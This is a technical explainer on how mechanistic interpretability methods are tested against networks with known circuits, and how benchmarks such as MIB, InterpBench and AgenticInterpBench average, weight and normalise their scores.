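# Combining Scores Across Tasks When Interpretability Methods Are Tested Against Known Mechanisms

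## How is an interpretability method tested against a known mechanism?

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs. Its methods take a network and one behaviour, such as adding two numbers, and return a claim about which internal parts produce that behaviour. The claim is hard to check in an ordinary network because nobody knows the right answer. Researchers therefore also run the methods on networks whose workings they know in advance, score each claim against the known mechanism, and average the scores over many behaviours to rank the methods. The usefulness of this average depends first on what a single score measures and where the "known" mechanism came from.

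### Components, edges and interventions

Most of the networks in these tests are transformers, the design behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer's components are attention heads, which move information between token positions, and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which transforms the information at each position. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for this research, describes every component as reading from and writing to a shared "residual stream". Each component can therefore read what any earlier one wrote, so there is an edge, or possible connection, from each component to every later one. A circuit is a subgraph of these components and edges that is said to carry out one task. Even small, old models have many edges to search. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic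 Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) counts some 32,000 in GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model from 2019.

The basic experiment is the interchange intervention. Suppose one attention head computes whether an addition carries a one, and a later MLP adds the tens digits. On the input 17 + 25, the ones digits sum to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. On 30 + 47, the carry is 0. The experimenter runs the network on 17 + 25 but replaces the head's activation (the numbers it outputs) with its activation on 30 + 47. If the head holds the carry and nothing else, the network should answer 32. The example is adapted from *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests methods on several language models.

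Researchers can also test a single edge by overwriting only what the MLP receives from the head, while other components still receive the original value. To test a whole proposed circuit, they overwrite everything outside it. If the network still does the task, the circuit is faithful. Some researchers overwrite with zeros or an average activation instead of a value from another input, and this choice can change the result.

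### Where the known mechanisms come from

The most direct way to know a network's mechanism is to specify it in advance. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to transformer parts. An operation on each token separately becomes an MLP, and an operation that selects some positions and averages over them becomes an attention head. The compiler represents the program as a graph, lists the values each variable can take, translates each operation into a block, assigns the blocks to layers and fills in the weights. Each variable gets its own dimensions in the residual stream.

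One of their programs computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". In the compiled model, an MLP marks each "x", and the attention head after it averages the marks. The model also has an attention layer before these two and an MLP after them. Both do nothing, so a method that gives either one an important role is wrong.

Compiled models are unusual networks, though, because most of their weights are zero and they use only a small part of their capacity for the task. Lindner and colleagues call success on them "a minimum bar". They also tried to make the models more natural by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model kept nearly perfect accuracy, but the average cosine similarity between its layer outputs and the original's was only about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. The compressed model encoded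 each token's target position differently, which shows that correct answers do not guarantee that a trained network still has the intended mechanism.

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, train networks from scratch to follow a given circuit and then check that they do. They start from interchange intervention training, a method by Atticus Geiger and colleagues that assigns each node of the desired circuit to some components of the new network and rewards the two for reacting alike to interventions. Its weakness is that it never touches the unassigned components. A network that is supposed to compute 3x + 2 in one of its three nodes can give every answer correctly while the other two nodes also contribute. The stricter version of Gupta and colleagues uses three losses, which are penalties that training drives down:

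- The interchange loss intervenes on a circuit node and on the components assigned to it, and penalises any difference between the two outputs.
- The strictness loss intervenes on a component outside the circuit, and penalises any departure from the correct output.
- The behaviour loss penalises wrong answers when nobody intervenes at all.

Gupta and colleagues trained their 16 main models until both kinds of intervention gave the required output in 100% of validation cases. They then measured each node's effect, the share of input pairs on which an interchange intervention at that node makes the output wrong. Most nodes inside the circuits have an effect at or near 1. Outside the circuits, the largest effect in any model is 0.09, and in most models it rounds to zero. Replacing activations with their averages gives the same separation.

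Replacing the activations of nodes outside the circuit with zeros does affect the output. In one model, the median effect of these nodes is then 0.75. Gupta and colleagues concede that the circuits may not be "entirely true", but add that zeroing has a poor reputation as a test. Another, fairly harmless explanation is that the strictness loss allows an outside component to add a constant to the output, which zeroing removes. The known circuits are therefore a sound reference for methods that swap activations between inputs, but a less certain one for methods that zero them.

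The collection has since grown to 86 models, 85 of them based on Tracr programs. All are small, and each does a single task. Looking back on his own website, Gupta calls the work elegant but useless, because the training does not scale and the number of interventions grows far too quickly if they are applied naively. The work still seems useful for comparing methods. If a method fails on a tiny network with a clean circuit, there is little reason to trust it on a large one, although a method that succeeds on the tiny network may still fail on the large one.

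Tests on large natural models are looser, because the researcher knows the task's logic but only assumes that the network follows it. Mueller and colleagues write down a causal model of the task, such as the carry-the-one procedure, and score how well a method can find where a given variable is located in a language model. The score is the share of interventions on which the language model and the causal model give the same output. With the method that did best overall, the carry variable scored 54% in Llama-3.1 8B and 31% in Gemma-2 2B, averaged over layers, and Mueller and colleagues suggest that these models may contain no such variable. A low score alone therefore doesn't show whether the method is poor or the hypothesis is wrong.

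### Why circuits found by people are weaker references

Early comparisons of methods relied heavily on circuits that human analysts had traced in natural models. The best known is for indirect object identification (IOI), the task of completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced this behavior in GPT-2 small to 26 attention heads, which together reach 87% of the full model's performance. They acknowledge gaps in their analysis, which left out the MLPs. When they disabled all the heads that normally copy the right name to the output, performance fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over. They also searched for damaging combinations of heads and found sets whose removal affected the circuit and the full model very differently.

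Gupta and colleagues measured node effects in GPT-2 small on this task and found that the first layer's MLP has an effect of 0.999, yet the reference circuit does not contain it. A method that ranks that MLP's edges highly therefore loses points for what looks like a correct finding. Even with that MLP set aside, some nodes outside the circuit have larger effects than some inside it.

A circuit may also be only one of several correct answers. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, extracted 75 circuits for a simple copying task from five language models, varying how common the words in the prompts were. The circuits differed in structure, but the researchers found no reliable evidence that they computed different things. Repeated runs under one condition also gave different edges. If several subgraphs can perform the task, a published circuit is an arbitrary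 choice among them, and a method can lose points for finding another. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, used published circuits as ground truth and said that imperfections in those circuits add noise to the measurement.

### The methods that recur

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), from Conmy and colleagues, works backwards from the output. It tests one edge at a time by replacing the edge's activations with those from an altered input, and removes the edge permanently if the model's output distribution shifts by less than a threshold.

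Subnetwork Probing (SP) learns a mask by gradient descent, with a reward for preserving the output and a penalty for each part the mask keeps. Node SP masks components, while edge SP masks connections.

Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of removing each edge, for all edges at once, by multiplying the change in the edge's activation by the slope of the performance measure. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass through the network, but the estimates can be inaccurate. On one task, Syed and colleagues found only a weak correlation (R² = 0.27) between these estimates and the exact effects. EAP-IG (EAP with integrated gradients) averages the slope over several points between the two inputs or activations, which helps where the relationship between activation and performance is curved.

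Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a variable from a causal model instead of a circuit. It learns directions in a hidden vector such that swapping the vector's values along those directions between inputs changes the output as the causal model predicts.

### AUROC by hand

When the true edges are known, the usual score is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Take a toy network with an input, a head A, a later head B and an output. It has six possible edges. Suppose the true circuit is the chain from input to A to B to output, and a method gives these made-up importance scores:

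| Edge | Score | In the true circuit? |
|---|---|---|
| input → A | 0.9 | yes |
| B → output | 0.7 | yes |
| input → B | 0.5 | no |
| A → B | 0.4 | yes |
| A → output | 0.2 | no |
| input → output | 0.1 | no |

Three true and three false edges make nine pairs. The true edges with scores of 0.9 and 0.7 each score higher than all three false edges, which gives six correct pairs. The true edge with a score of 0.4 scores higher than two of the false edges, which brings the total to eight. The AUROC is therefore 8/9, or about 0.89. A tie would count as half a correct pair, and random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average.

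The name comes from an equivalent calculation, in which one gradually lowers a threshold through the scores and, at each step, plots the share of true edges accepted against the share of false edges accepted. The area under the resulting curve is again 8/9. This calculation also works for ACDC, which returns a subgraph and no ranking, because one can run ACDC at many thresholds and plot each result.

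The measure depends only on the order of the scores, so it can compare methods that use different scales. But when true edges are rare, a method can do well on it even if its highest-ranked edges are false. With 5 true edges and 1,000 false ones, a method that ranks 20 false edges first and the 5 true ones next scores 0.98.

A method's score also depends on whether nodes or edges are scored. To give node SP an edge score, Gupta and colleagues count an edge as found when the method keeps both of its endpoints. Under this rule, a node method that correctly keeps A and B in the toy network is counted as finding all six edges, three of them false. This conversion may account for some of node SP's deficit on an edge measure.

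A single network also provides only weak evidence. Mueller and colleagues trained their own IOI model with known edges. A version of EAP-IG reached 0.81 on this model, while random scores reached 0.44. Exact patching of each edge, the slow procedure that EAP approximates, reached only 0.28, well below chance. They suspect this is partly because they ran it on fewer examples.

### What lies under one average

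A headline number such as "mean AUROC 0.80" sits on top of several levels of data.

| Level | What varies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Method | the procedure under test | Gupta and colleagues compare five |
| Task | the behaviour and its reference | 16 in the same comparison |
| Model | the network that does the task | Mueller and colleagues use four natural ones |
| Seed | random choices in training or in the search | Bayat Makou and colleagues repeat each extraction three times |
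| Prompt | the inputs on which one score rests | in *MIB*'s public test sets, 50 for one task and 1,188 for another |

Each prompt belongs to only one task, but every method can in principle run on every task. In practice, some combinations are missing. If the easy and hard halves of *MIB*'s science questions count as two tasks, five tasks and four natural models make 20 combinations, and the circuit results cover 11 of them. In *InterpBench*, each task has its own model, so the effect of a hard task can't be separated from that of an awkward network. Many results can also come from very few tasks. The 75 circuits of Bayat Makou and colleagues all come from one task, with five models, five conditions and three repeats.

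Three quantities summarise scores at any of these levels. Suppose a method has AUROCs of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.70 and 0.60 on five tasks. The mean is 4.00 / 5 = 0.80.

The standard deviation describes how far the individual task scores typically lie from that mean. The differences from the mean are 0.15, 0.10, 0.05, −0.10 and −0.20, and their squares add up to 0.085. Dividing by four, one less than the number of tasks, and taking the square root gives 0.146.

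The standard error describes how much the mean would move if one drew another five tasks from the same source. It is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of tasks, 0.146 / √5 = 0.065. With 20 equally varied tasks, the standard deviation would stay near 0.146, but the standard error would fall to 0.033.

The number under that square root has to be the number of tasks. If someone runs each of the five tasks with three seeds and each task's score is the same across seeds, entering all 15 scores into the formula lowers the standard error from 0.065 to 0.035, even though the method has still been tested on only five tasks.

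## How do current benchmarks combine their task scores?

Current benchmarks differ in whether they average scores and what they average over. *MIB* reports a grid of separate scores without averaging them. AgenticInterpBench, a newer benchmark, averages over whole circuits for one measure and over individual components for another. None of the main results tables discussed below includes confidence intervals.

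### MIB and its uneven grid

*MIB* (Mueller and colleagues) gives each method a separate score for each combination of task and model. Each score already combines several measurements, as *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes. A method supplies circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the network. The benchmark measures faithfulness at each size and combines the nine values into one area. It does so in two ways. CPR rewards circuits that perform the task well (higher is better), and CMD measures how far circuits depart from the full model's behaviour (0 is best). For arithmetic, the benchmark also averages the addition and subtraction scores.

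Mueller and colleagues describe EAP-IG-inputs, the version of EAP-IG that works between two inputs instead of two activations, as the best method on average, but they don't publish the average. Others have since relied on this judgment. For example, Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, used EAP-IG-inputs as their baseline because it had done best overall.

Readers who want to check such a verdict have to choose the weights themselves, and the grid has more cells for some tasks than for others. It includes a model on a task only if the model answers at least 75% of the task's questions correctly. Even small models can do IOI, so IOI has four cells, while arithmetic has one.

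| Task | Cells | Weight if cells count equally | Weight if tasks count equally | Weight by number of test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 4 | 36% | 20% | 44% |
| Multiple choice | 3 | 27% | 20% | 2% |
| Science questions, easy | 2 | 18% | 20% | 26% |
| Science questions, hard | 1 | 9% | 20% | 6% |
| Arithmetic | 1 | 9% | 20% | 22% |

The simplest choice, a plain average of the 11 cells, gives IOI four times the weight of arithmetic only because weaker models can also do IOI. It also gives Llama-3.1, which has five cells, five times the weight of GPT-2, which has one. Weighting by number of prompts almost removes the multiple-choice task, which has only 50 test prompts per model.

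### The shared task: many empty cells and no ranking rule

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on the analysis of language models, ran a competition on *MIB* in 2025. The call for submissions, BlackboxNLP's *Shared Task* (2025), let teams submit results for a subset of the models and tasks. It treated CPR and CMD as separate metrics and gave no rule for combining the scores for each model and task into a ranking. Arad and colleagues, who report the results, don't give one either. They conclude that there is "no clear winner" and that the best method seems to depend on the metric.

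Three teams entered eight circuit-finding methods, five of which appear in the results tables. With 11 task-model pairs, these five methods could have 55 scores per metric, but the tables contain 21. On CPR, only IOI on GPT-2, IOI on Qwen-2.5, and multiple choice on Qwen-2.5 have scores from all five methods.

With so many gaps, an average over whichever cells a team submitted means little. The baseline EAP-IG-inputs has a CPR score in all 11 cells. Its average is 1.55 over the three cells that all entries share, and 1.68 over the nine cells that one team, Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues, filled. The method is the same, so the gain of 0.13 comes entirely from the added cells. The Nikankin entry, which discards edges whose estimated effect changes sign when the training data are resampled, beats the baseline over those nine cells with an average of 1.74, but ties it at 1.55 over the three shared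 cells.

On CMD, where lower is better, Arad and colleagues credit this entry with "especially strong" scores. It has the best or joint best score in four of its nine cells, but its mean is 0.08, against 0.05 for the EAP-IG-inputs baseline on the same cells. The difference comes almost entirely from multiple choice on Llama-3.1, where the entry scores 0.45 and the baseline 0.14. Without that cell, the two means are practically equal. Counting wins hides this failure, while taking a mean lets it outweigh the other eight cells. Neither method is wrong, but a benchmark should state which one it uses.

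A more basic problem is that the tables seem to compare entries' scores on *MIB*'s private test set with baseline scores on the public one. Arad and colleagues label all the scores as results on the private set, which entrants could not see. But the baseline's scores on the three shared cells (CPR of 1.85, 1.63 and 1.16) are the ones that Mondorf and colleagues list as published results on the public set. For the private set, Mondorf and colleagues give 1.89, 1.73 and 1.15. The difference matters where margins are small. With the private figures, the baseline averages 1.59 over the three cells, and the Nikankin entry is slightly behind it instead of level.

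### An entrant's own average

Mondorf and colleagues did publish averages for their entry, over the three shared cells, which they describe as mandatory. They tested whether combining several methods works better than using one. Their parallel ensemble averages the edge scores from EAP and the two versions of EAP-IG. Their sequential ensemble uses EAP-IG-inputs scores as the starting point for edge pruning, a slower method that learns which edges to keep. The hybrid averages all four sets of scores. These are the CPR results on the private test set:

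| Method | IOI, GPT-2 | IOI, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-inputs | 1.89 | 1.73 | 1.15 | 1.59 |
| Sequential | 2.37 | 1.71 | 1.16 | 1.75 |
| Parallel | 2.11 | 1.88 | 0.79 | 1.59 |
| Hybrid | 2.43 | 1.88 | 1.19 | 1.83 |

Almost all of the sequential ensemble's average gain of 0.16 comes from one small model on one task, although Mondorf and colleagues write that the method improves performance "across tasks". It gains 0.48 on GPT-2, loses 0.02 on the second cell and gains 0.01 on the third. The parallel ensemble, which they credit with consistent improvements, has the same average as the baseline because a large loss on multiple choice cancels its gains on IOI. The hybrid beats the baseline in every cell, but about three quarters of its total gain comes from GPT-2.

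Two of the three cells are for IOI, so the plain average gives that task two thirds of the weight. The parallel ensemble ties with the baseline under this average, but falls behind it, 1.39 to 1.48, when the two IOI cells are averaged first and the result is then averaged with the other task.

The hybrid and the baseline both average 0.03 on CMD, though Mondorf and colleagues claim the lowest average for the hybrid. The baseline's three rounded scores add up to slightly less than the hybrid's (0.08 against 0.09), but the table rounds scores to two decimals, so it doesn't show which method is better.

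They combined the two metrics only once, when they tuned edge pruning's settings by minimising CMD minus CPR. The formula gives both metrics the same weight, but CPR differs between their methods by tenths and CMD by hundredths, so CPR probably determined most of the choices. This may partly explain why their gains are on CPR.

### The average layer or the best layer

The competition's second track was about finding where a language model stores a given variable. Each cell of the results table gives the mean success rate of interventions over the counterfactual datasets and all the layers tested, with the best result at any layer in brackets.

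The mean and the maximum over layers can rank methods in opposite orders. For the answer token in multiple-choice questions on Gemma-2, DAS scores 95% averaged over layers, while swapping the whole hidden vector scores 61%. At the best layer, DAS scores 97% and the whole-vector swap scores 100%. The mean favors methods that work throughout the network, but it also lowers a method's score for failing at layers where the variable may not exist. The maximum depends on only one layer, and with many layers to choose from, it may be high partly by chance.

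This track includes RAVEL, a dataset by Jing Huang and colleagues (2024) that predates *MIB* and tests whether a method can isolate one attribute of an entity. *MIB* uses RAVEL's questions about cities and scores country, continent and language separately. A plain average over the track's cells would therefore count RAVEL three times per model, but arithmetic, which has a single carry variable, only once.

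These weights would affect the track's main result. One team entered two extensions of DAS that add non-linear functions, and Arad and colleagues report "significant gains" over DAS "across tasks and models". On RAVEL, which the team ran only on Llama-3.1, the gains are 8 to 12 percentage points. On the other tasks, the differences range from a loss of 1 point to a gain of 4. Arad and colleagues give no interval or test to show that the gains are significant. They also warn that such flexible methods might learn a variable that the model doesn't contain.

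### AgenticInterpBench: components for one score, circuits for another

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, test a later stage, explaining a circuit after it has been located. In their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, a language model agent has to say what the circuit's parts do. The benchmark uses 84 of the InterpBench networks and leaves out the IOI networks because an agent might remember published findings about them. The 84 circuits have 163 components in total, 120 MLPs and 43 attention heads. Each circuit has between one and ten components, with an average of 1.94.

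For each component, the agent chooses one of five tags and writes a short note on its role:

- An indicator detects a property of a single input.
- An aggregator summarises several positions, for example as a count.
- A router copies content from one position to another.
- A mapper transforms the value at each position separately.
- A combiner merges two or more signals.

In the network that tracks the fraction of "x" tokens, the MLP is an indicator and the attention head is an aggregator. Khan and colleagues derived the right answers by tracing each component back to the program the network implements. The agent also has to describe the whole circuit's task.

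The HyVE agent examines one component at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test refutes the hypothesis, the agent tries again, up to three times. It receives the list of tags only after it has worked through every component.

They ran HyVE with four language models and published four scores for each:

| Measure | Averaged over | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
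|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag accuracy | 163 components | **0.79** | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 163 components | 0.58 | **0.59** | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 84 circuits | 0.75 | **0.83** | 0.63 | 0.25 |
| Code success | all code runs | **0.93** | 0.80 | 0.52 | 0.62 |

No model is best on every measure, and Khan and colleagues publish no overall score. Averaging all four measures would put Claude first (0.76 to 0.75), but leaving out code success would put Gemini first (0.73 to 0.71).

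The first two measures are micro-averages, so they give a circuit with ten components ten times the weight of a circuit with one, whereas task accuracy weights them equally. Suppose an agent tags nine of ten components correctly in one large circuit and gets five of ten single-component circuits right. Its accuracy is 70% (14/20) when pooled over components, but 54% when averaged over the 11 circuits.

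Pooling also gives common roles more influence. Of the 163 components, 72 are mappers. All the aggregators and routers are attention heads, and all the other components are MLPs. An agent that called every MLP a mapper and every head an aggregator, without any analysis, would get 104 of 163 right, or 0.64. Qwen's 0.67 is barely higher, and even Claude's 0.79 looks less impressive by comparison. Qwen's 0.25 for description quality probably better reflects how much it understood.

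Code success has the most unusual weights, because they depend partly on how many attempts the agent makes. After an error, the agent may try again, up to five attempts per stage. If it succeeds on the first attempt in one stage and on the fifth in another, the pooled rate is 2/6, or 33%, although the average of the two stages' rates is 60%.

Two language models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, judge the written answers. They score each component note 0, 1 or 2 and mark each task description right or wrong. Khan and colleagues rescale the component scores to run from 0 to 1, keep the lower of the two models' scores for each answer, and then average the results. They argue that crediting a false explanation is worse than undervaluing an incomplete one.

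The order of these steps matters. The judges give GPT-5.4 a task accuracy of 0.73 and 0.67, but its published score is 0.63, lower than either, because the judges reject partly different descriptions. Claude gets 0.77 from both judges, and its published score is only 0.02 lower. The rule therefore penalises disagreement between judges as well as poor answers. The ranking on task accuracy would be the same with either judge alone. On description quality, the GPT judge puts Gemini ahead of Claude by 0.01, the Gemini judge puts Claude ahead by 0.01, and averaging the judges produces a tie. An appendix to the paper names Claude as the best on this measure, but the two models are best treated as equal.

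Khan and colleagues also had two human annotators rate all four models' answers on ten circuits, and again kept the lower score. Agreement between the annotators and the judges was 0.76 for component notes and 0.80 for task descriptions, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The main table reports no measure of spread, but an appendix gives means and standard deviations over three runs on 31 of the circuits. On task accuracy, Gemini averages 0.86 with a standard deviation of 0.01 and Claude 0.72 with 0.05, so the gap between them is not due to one unusual run. These standard deviations measure only the variation when the same agent repeats the same circuits. Qwen's tag accuracy is 0.75 on these 31 circuits, with a standard deviation of 0.01, but 0.67 on all 84, even though Khan and colleagues chose the 31 to resemble the full set in its mix of components. The choice of circuits therefore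 changed the score far more than repetition did, and no published figure measures the variation it causes.

They also counted wins in their tests of HyVE's design. Removing either the observation stage or the validation stage lowered task accuracy for every model, by 1 to 18 points. On the two component measures, the full agent did better in 14 of 16 comparisons. Counting wins gives a difference of 0.01 the same weight as one of 0.08, but it is fair enough here because the full agent's two losses were both by only 0.01.

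A correct answer also earns full credit regardless of how the agent reached it. On the 31 circuits, Claude Code, a general coding agent running the same Claude model without HyVE's fixed steps, matched HyVE's task accuracy of 0.77. It carried out a causal intervention on only 15 of them, and on four it inferred the task from the examples without loading the network.

Khan and colleagues also tried HyVE on a natural model, Llama-3-8B, using a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers. Human raters judged eight of Claude's component descriptions correct and two partly correct. GPT-5.4 had six correct and three partly correct. Gemini, joint best at describing components on the benchmark, had one correct, two partly correct and seven wrong, often because it mistook signals that only correlate with the answer for causes. One circuit is too few to overturn a result from 84, but it is a reason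 not to assume that a ranking on small synthetic networks will hold elsewhere.

### The practices side by side

| Results | Steps of averaging | What gets more weight | Spread shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MIB* circuit scores in the shared task | prompts, then nine circuit sizes; cells stay separate | no overall score | none |
| Mondorf and colleagues' entry | plain mean of three cells | IOI, with two of the three | none |
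| Shared task, causal variables | datasets and layers; best layer in brackets | no overall score | none |
| AgenticInterpBench, tags and notes | all components pooled; lower judge score for notes | large circuits and common roles | three runs, on 31 circuits |
| AgenticInterpBench, task accuracy | lower judge score, then mean over circuits | nothing; circuits count equally | three runs, on 31 circuits |
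| AgenticInterpBench, code success | all code runs pooled | stages with many failed attempts | three runs, on 31 circuits |

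## How can different methods and metrics be put on a common scale?

The scores in these benchmarks have different worst and best values. Accuracy runs from 0 to 1, an AUROC of 0.5 is chance, CMD is best at 0 and CPR has no upper limit. A plain average of such numbers lets the measure with the widest range decide the result. The usual remedy is to restate each score as a position between a floor, which a trivial method would reach, and a ceiling, which is the best attainable score:

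normalised score = (score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

A result of 0 means the method did no better than the trivial method, 1 means it did as well as possible, and a negative number means it did worse than the trivial method.

### Choosing a floor and a ceiling

AgenticInterpBench, in which agents label the parts of known circuits, shows how much the floor matters. Of the 163 components that Khan and colleagues labelled, 72 are mappers, so an agent that always answers "mapper" scores 0.442. With that floor and a ceiling of 1, Claude's tag accuracy of 0.79 becomes (0.79 − 0.442) / (1 − 0.442) = 0.62, and Qwen's 0.67 becomes 0.41. Other trivial agents give other results:

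| Trivial agent | Floor | Claude (0.79) | Qwen (0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks one of the five tags at random | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Always answers "mapper" | 0.44 | 0.62 | 0.41 |
| Answers "mapper" for MLPs and "aggregator" for heads | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.09 |

Claude stays ahead of Qwen in every row because normalising can't change the order of two methods on a single task. However, it can change their order when scores are averaged over tasks. Suppose method A scores 0.80 and 0.60 on two tasks, and method B scores 0.70 and 0.72. B has the higher mean, 0.71 to 0.70. Normalising with floors of 0.5 and 0 changes A's scores to 0.60 and 0.60 and B's to 0.40 and 0.72, which puts A ahead, 0.60 to 0.56. Dividing by 0.5 doubles every difference on the first task, including differences that are only noise, so a task with a high floor implicitly gets more weight in the average.

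The ceiling needs as much care, because even a correct answer may not score 1. Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the true circuit with average activations in their 16 main networks with known circuits. Accuracy then ranged from 0.63 to 1.00 in the 14 networks that classify tokens, and was 0.00 and 0.53 in the two that output a number. The network that scored 0.00 computes the fraction of "x" tokens, and an answer counted as right only if it was within 0.05 of the original. With a tolerance of 0.25, the same circuit scores 0.84. On such a network, a method that finds exactly the right circuit would look like a failure unless the ceiling is set to the true circuit's score.

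### Random circuits and random networks

A randomly chosen circuit is an obvious floor for methods that find circuits. Mueller and colleagues gave every edge a random importance score, did this three times and averaged the results. The random circuits had a CMD between 0.68 and 0.75, depending on the task and model. Lower CMD is better and the ceiling, or best possible score, is 0, so the normalised score is (floor − score) / floor. EAP-IG-inputs has a CMD of 0.03 on IOI in GPT-2, which gives a normalised score of 0.96.

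Information flow routes does less well in this comparison. The method links two components when their vectors are similar and carries out no interventions. Mueller and colleagues describe it as better than random in most cases, and it does beat random in eight of the 11 cells. But in two of those eight the margin is 0.03 or less, and on IOI in Llama-3.1 the method's CMD is 0.83 against 0.74 for random circuits, which gives a normalised score of −0.12.

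A random circuit shows how well guessing would do in the trained network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends another baseline, which keeps the method but randomises the network. The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner, and the standard analysis of the time found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The equivalent for a neural network is to replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the whole analysis. Any score the method then gets can't come from anything the weights learned.

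The comparison can take the form of a significance test. The researcher runs the method on B random networks, counts how many of them score at least as high as the trained network, and computes

p = (1 + count) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. Twenty random networks are enough to reach p = 1/21, or 0.048, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

One experiment in the paper used probes, simple classifiers that learn to read a property from a network's activations. Probes on BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted whether a film review was positive or negative. They beat random guessing by a wide margin at every layer, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT at any layer. In another experiment, probes predicted the coordinates of named places from the activations of a small language model. The word vectors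 that enter its first layer already gave an R² (the share of variation explained) of about 0.45. Passing them through layers with random weights only lowered this to about 0.38, and the trained layers did slightly better than the random ones. With 0 as the baseline, the network seems to have built up a map of the places layer by layer, but a baseline of 0.38 shows that most of the location information was already in the word vectors.

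These experiments concern probes, and the idea needs some adapting for circuits. A random network has no true edges, so AUROC is meaningless on it. Faithfulness is still meaningful, because the network has outputs that a circuit could reproduce.

### AUROC when true edges are rare

AUROC is convenient to average because ranking edges at random has an expected score of 0.5 on every task. The normalised score is 2 × AUROC − 1, so the best method's 0.81 on Mueller and colleagues' own IOI network becomes 0.62. However, AUROC does not account for how many true and false edges there are.

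Someone who wants to read the resulting circuit needs to know its precision, which is the share of accepted edges that are true. Suppose that at some threshold a method accepts 90% of the true edges and 5% of the false ones, in a balanced network and in a sparse one with about as many edges as GPT-2 small:

| | Balanced network | Sparse network |
|---|---|---|
| True edges | 300 | 300 |
| False edges | 300 | 31,700 |
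| True edges accepted | 270 | 270 |
| False edges accepted | 15 | 1,585 |
| Precision | 95% | 15% |

Both networks give the same point on the ROC curve. If their true and false positive rates also match at every other threshold, their AUROCs are identical. But in the sparse network, about 85% of the edges the method lists are false.

Precision also has a drawback: the level expected by chance depends on the share of true edges. A random selection of edges would have a precision of 50% in the balanced network and 0.9% in the sparse one. The method's 15% precision in the sparse network therefore describes the circuit poorly, but is about 15 times better than chance. Raw precision should be averaged over tasks only if the share of true edges is similar in all of them. Normalising helps, giving 0.89 for the balanced network and 0.14 for the sparse one.

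### Faithfulness, CPR and CMD

Natural models have no known edges to count, so Mueller and colleagues score how much of the model's behaviour a circuit preserves. They start from the logit difference, m. A logit is the raw score that a model gives to a possible next token, and m is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the answer that would be right for the altered prompt. If C is the circuit, N the full network and ∅ the network with every component's activation replaced, faithfulness is

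f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

This is the same formula as before, with the empty circuit as the floor and the full model as the ceiling. If m is 4 for the full model, −3 with everything replaced and 2.6 for the circuit, then f = 5.6 / 7 = 0.8. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the right answer. On single prompts, the denominator can come close to zero, which makes the ratio unstable.

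Mueller and colleagues combine the faithfulness of circuits of many sizes so that no arbitrary choice of size decides the comparison. If C_k is the method's circuit with a share k of the network's edges,

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(C_k) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(C_k)| dk

CPR is the area under the faithfulness curve, and CMD is the area between the curve and the line at 1. A circuit that outperforms the full model raises CPR but also raises CMD, because CMD measures departure from the model's behaviour.

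In practice they measure ten sizes, the nine that a method supplies plus the whole network, where f is 1 by definition. They join the points with straight lines and add up the areas of the resulting trapezoids. This amounts to a weighted sum in which each size's weight is half the distance between its two neighbours, or half the distance to the only neighbour at either end. The faithfulness values in this example are made up:

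| Circuit size | Weight | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | 0.0 |
| 0.2% | 0.002 | 0.0 |
| 0.5% | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.0075 | 0.2 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| 10% | 0.075 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 100% | 0.25 | 1.0 |

Multiplying and adding gives a CPR of 1.06 and a CMD of 0.14.

The weights are very uneven because the sizes bunch together near zero. The six smallest circuits together have 7% of the total weight, while the 20% and 50% circuits together have 60%. Raising the faithfulness of all six small circuits from 0 to 1 would add 0.074 to CPR, less than the 0.08 added by raising that of the 50% circuit from 1.0 to 1.2. Mueller and colleagues intended the two measures to capture both small size and faithfulness, but a circuit with half the network's edges has more influence than all the circuits small enough that a person might be able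 to read them. A logarithmic size axis would shift weight towards small circuits.

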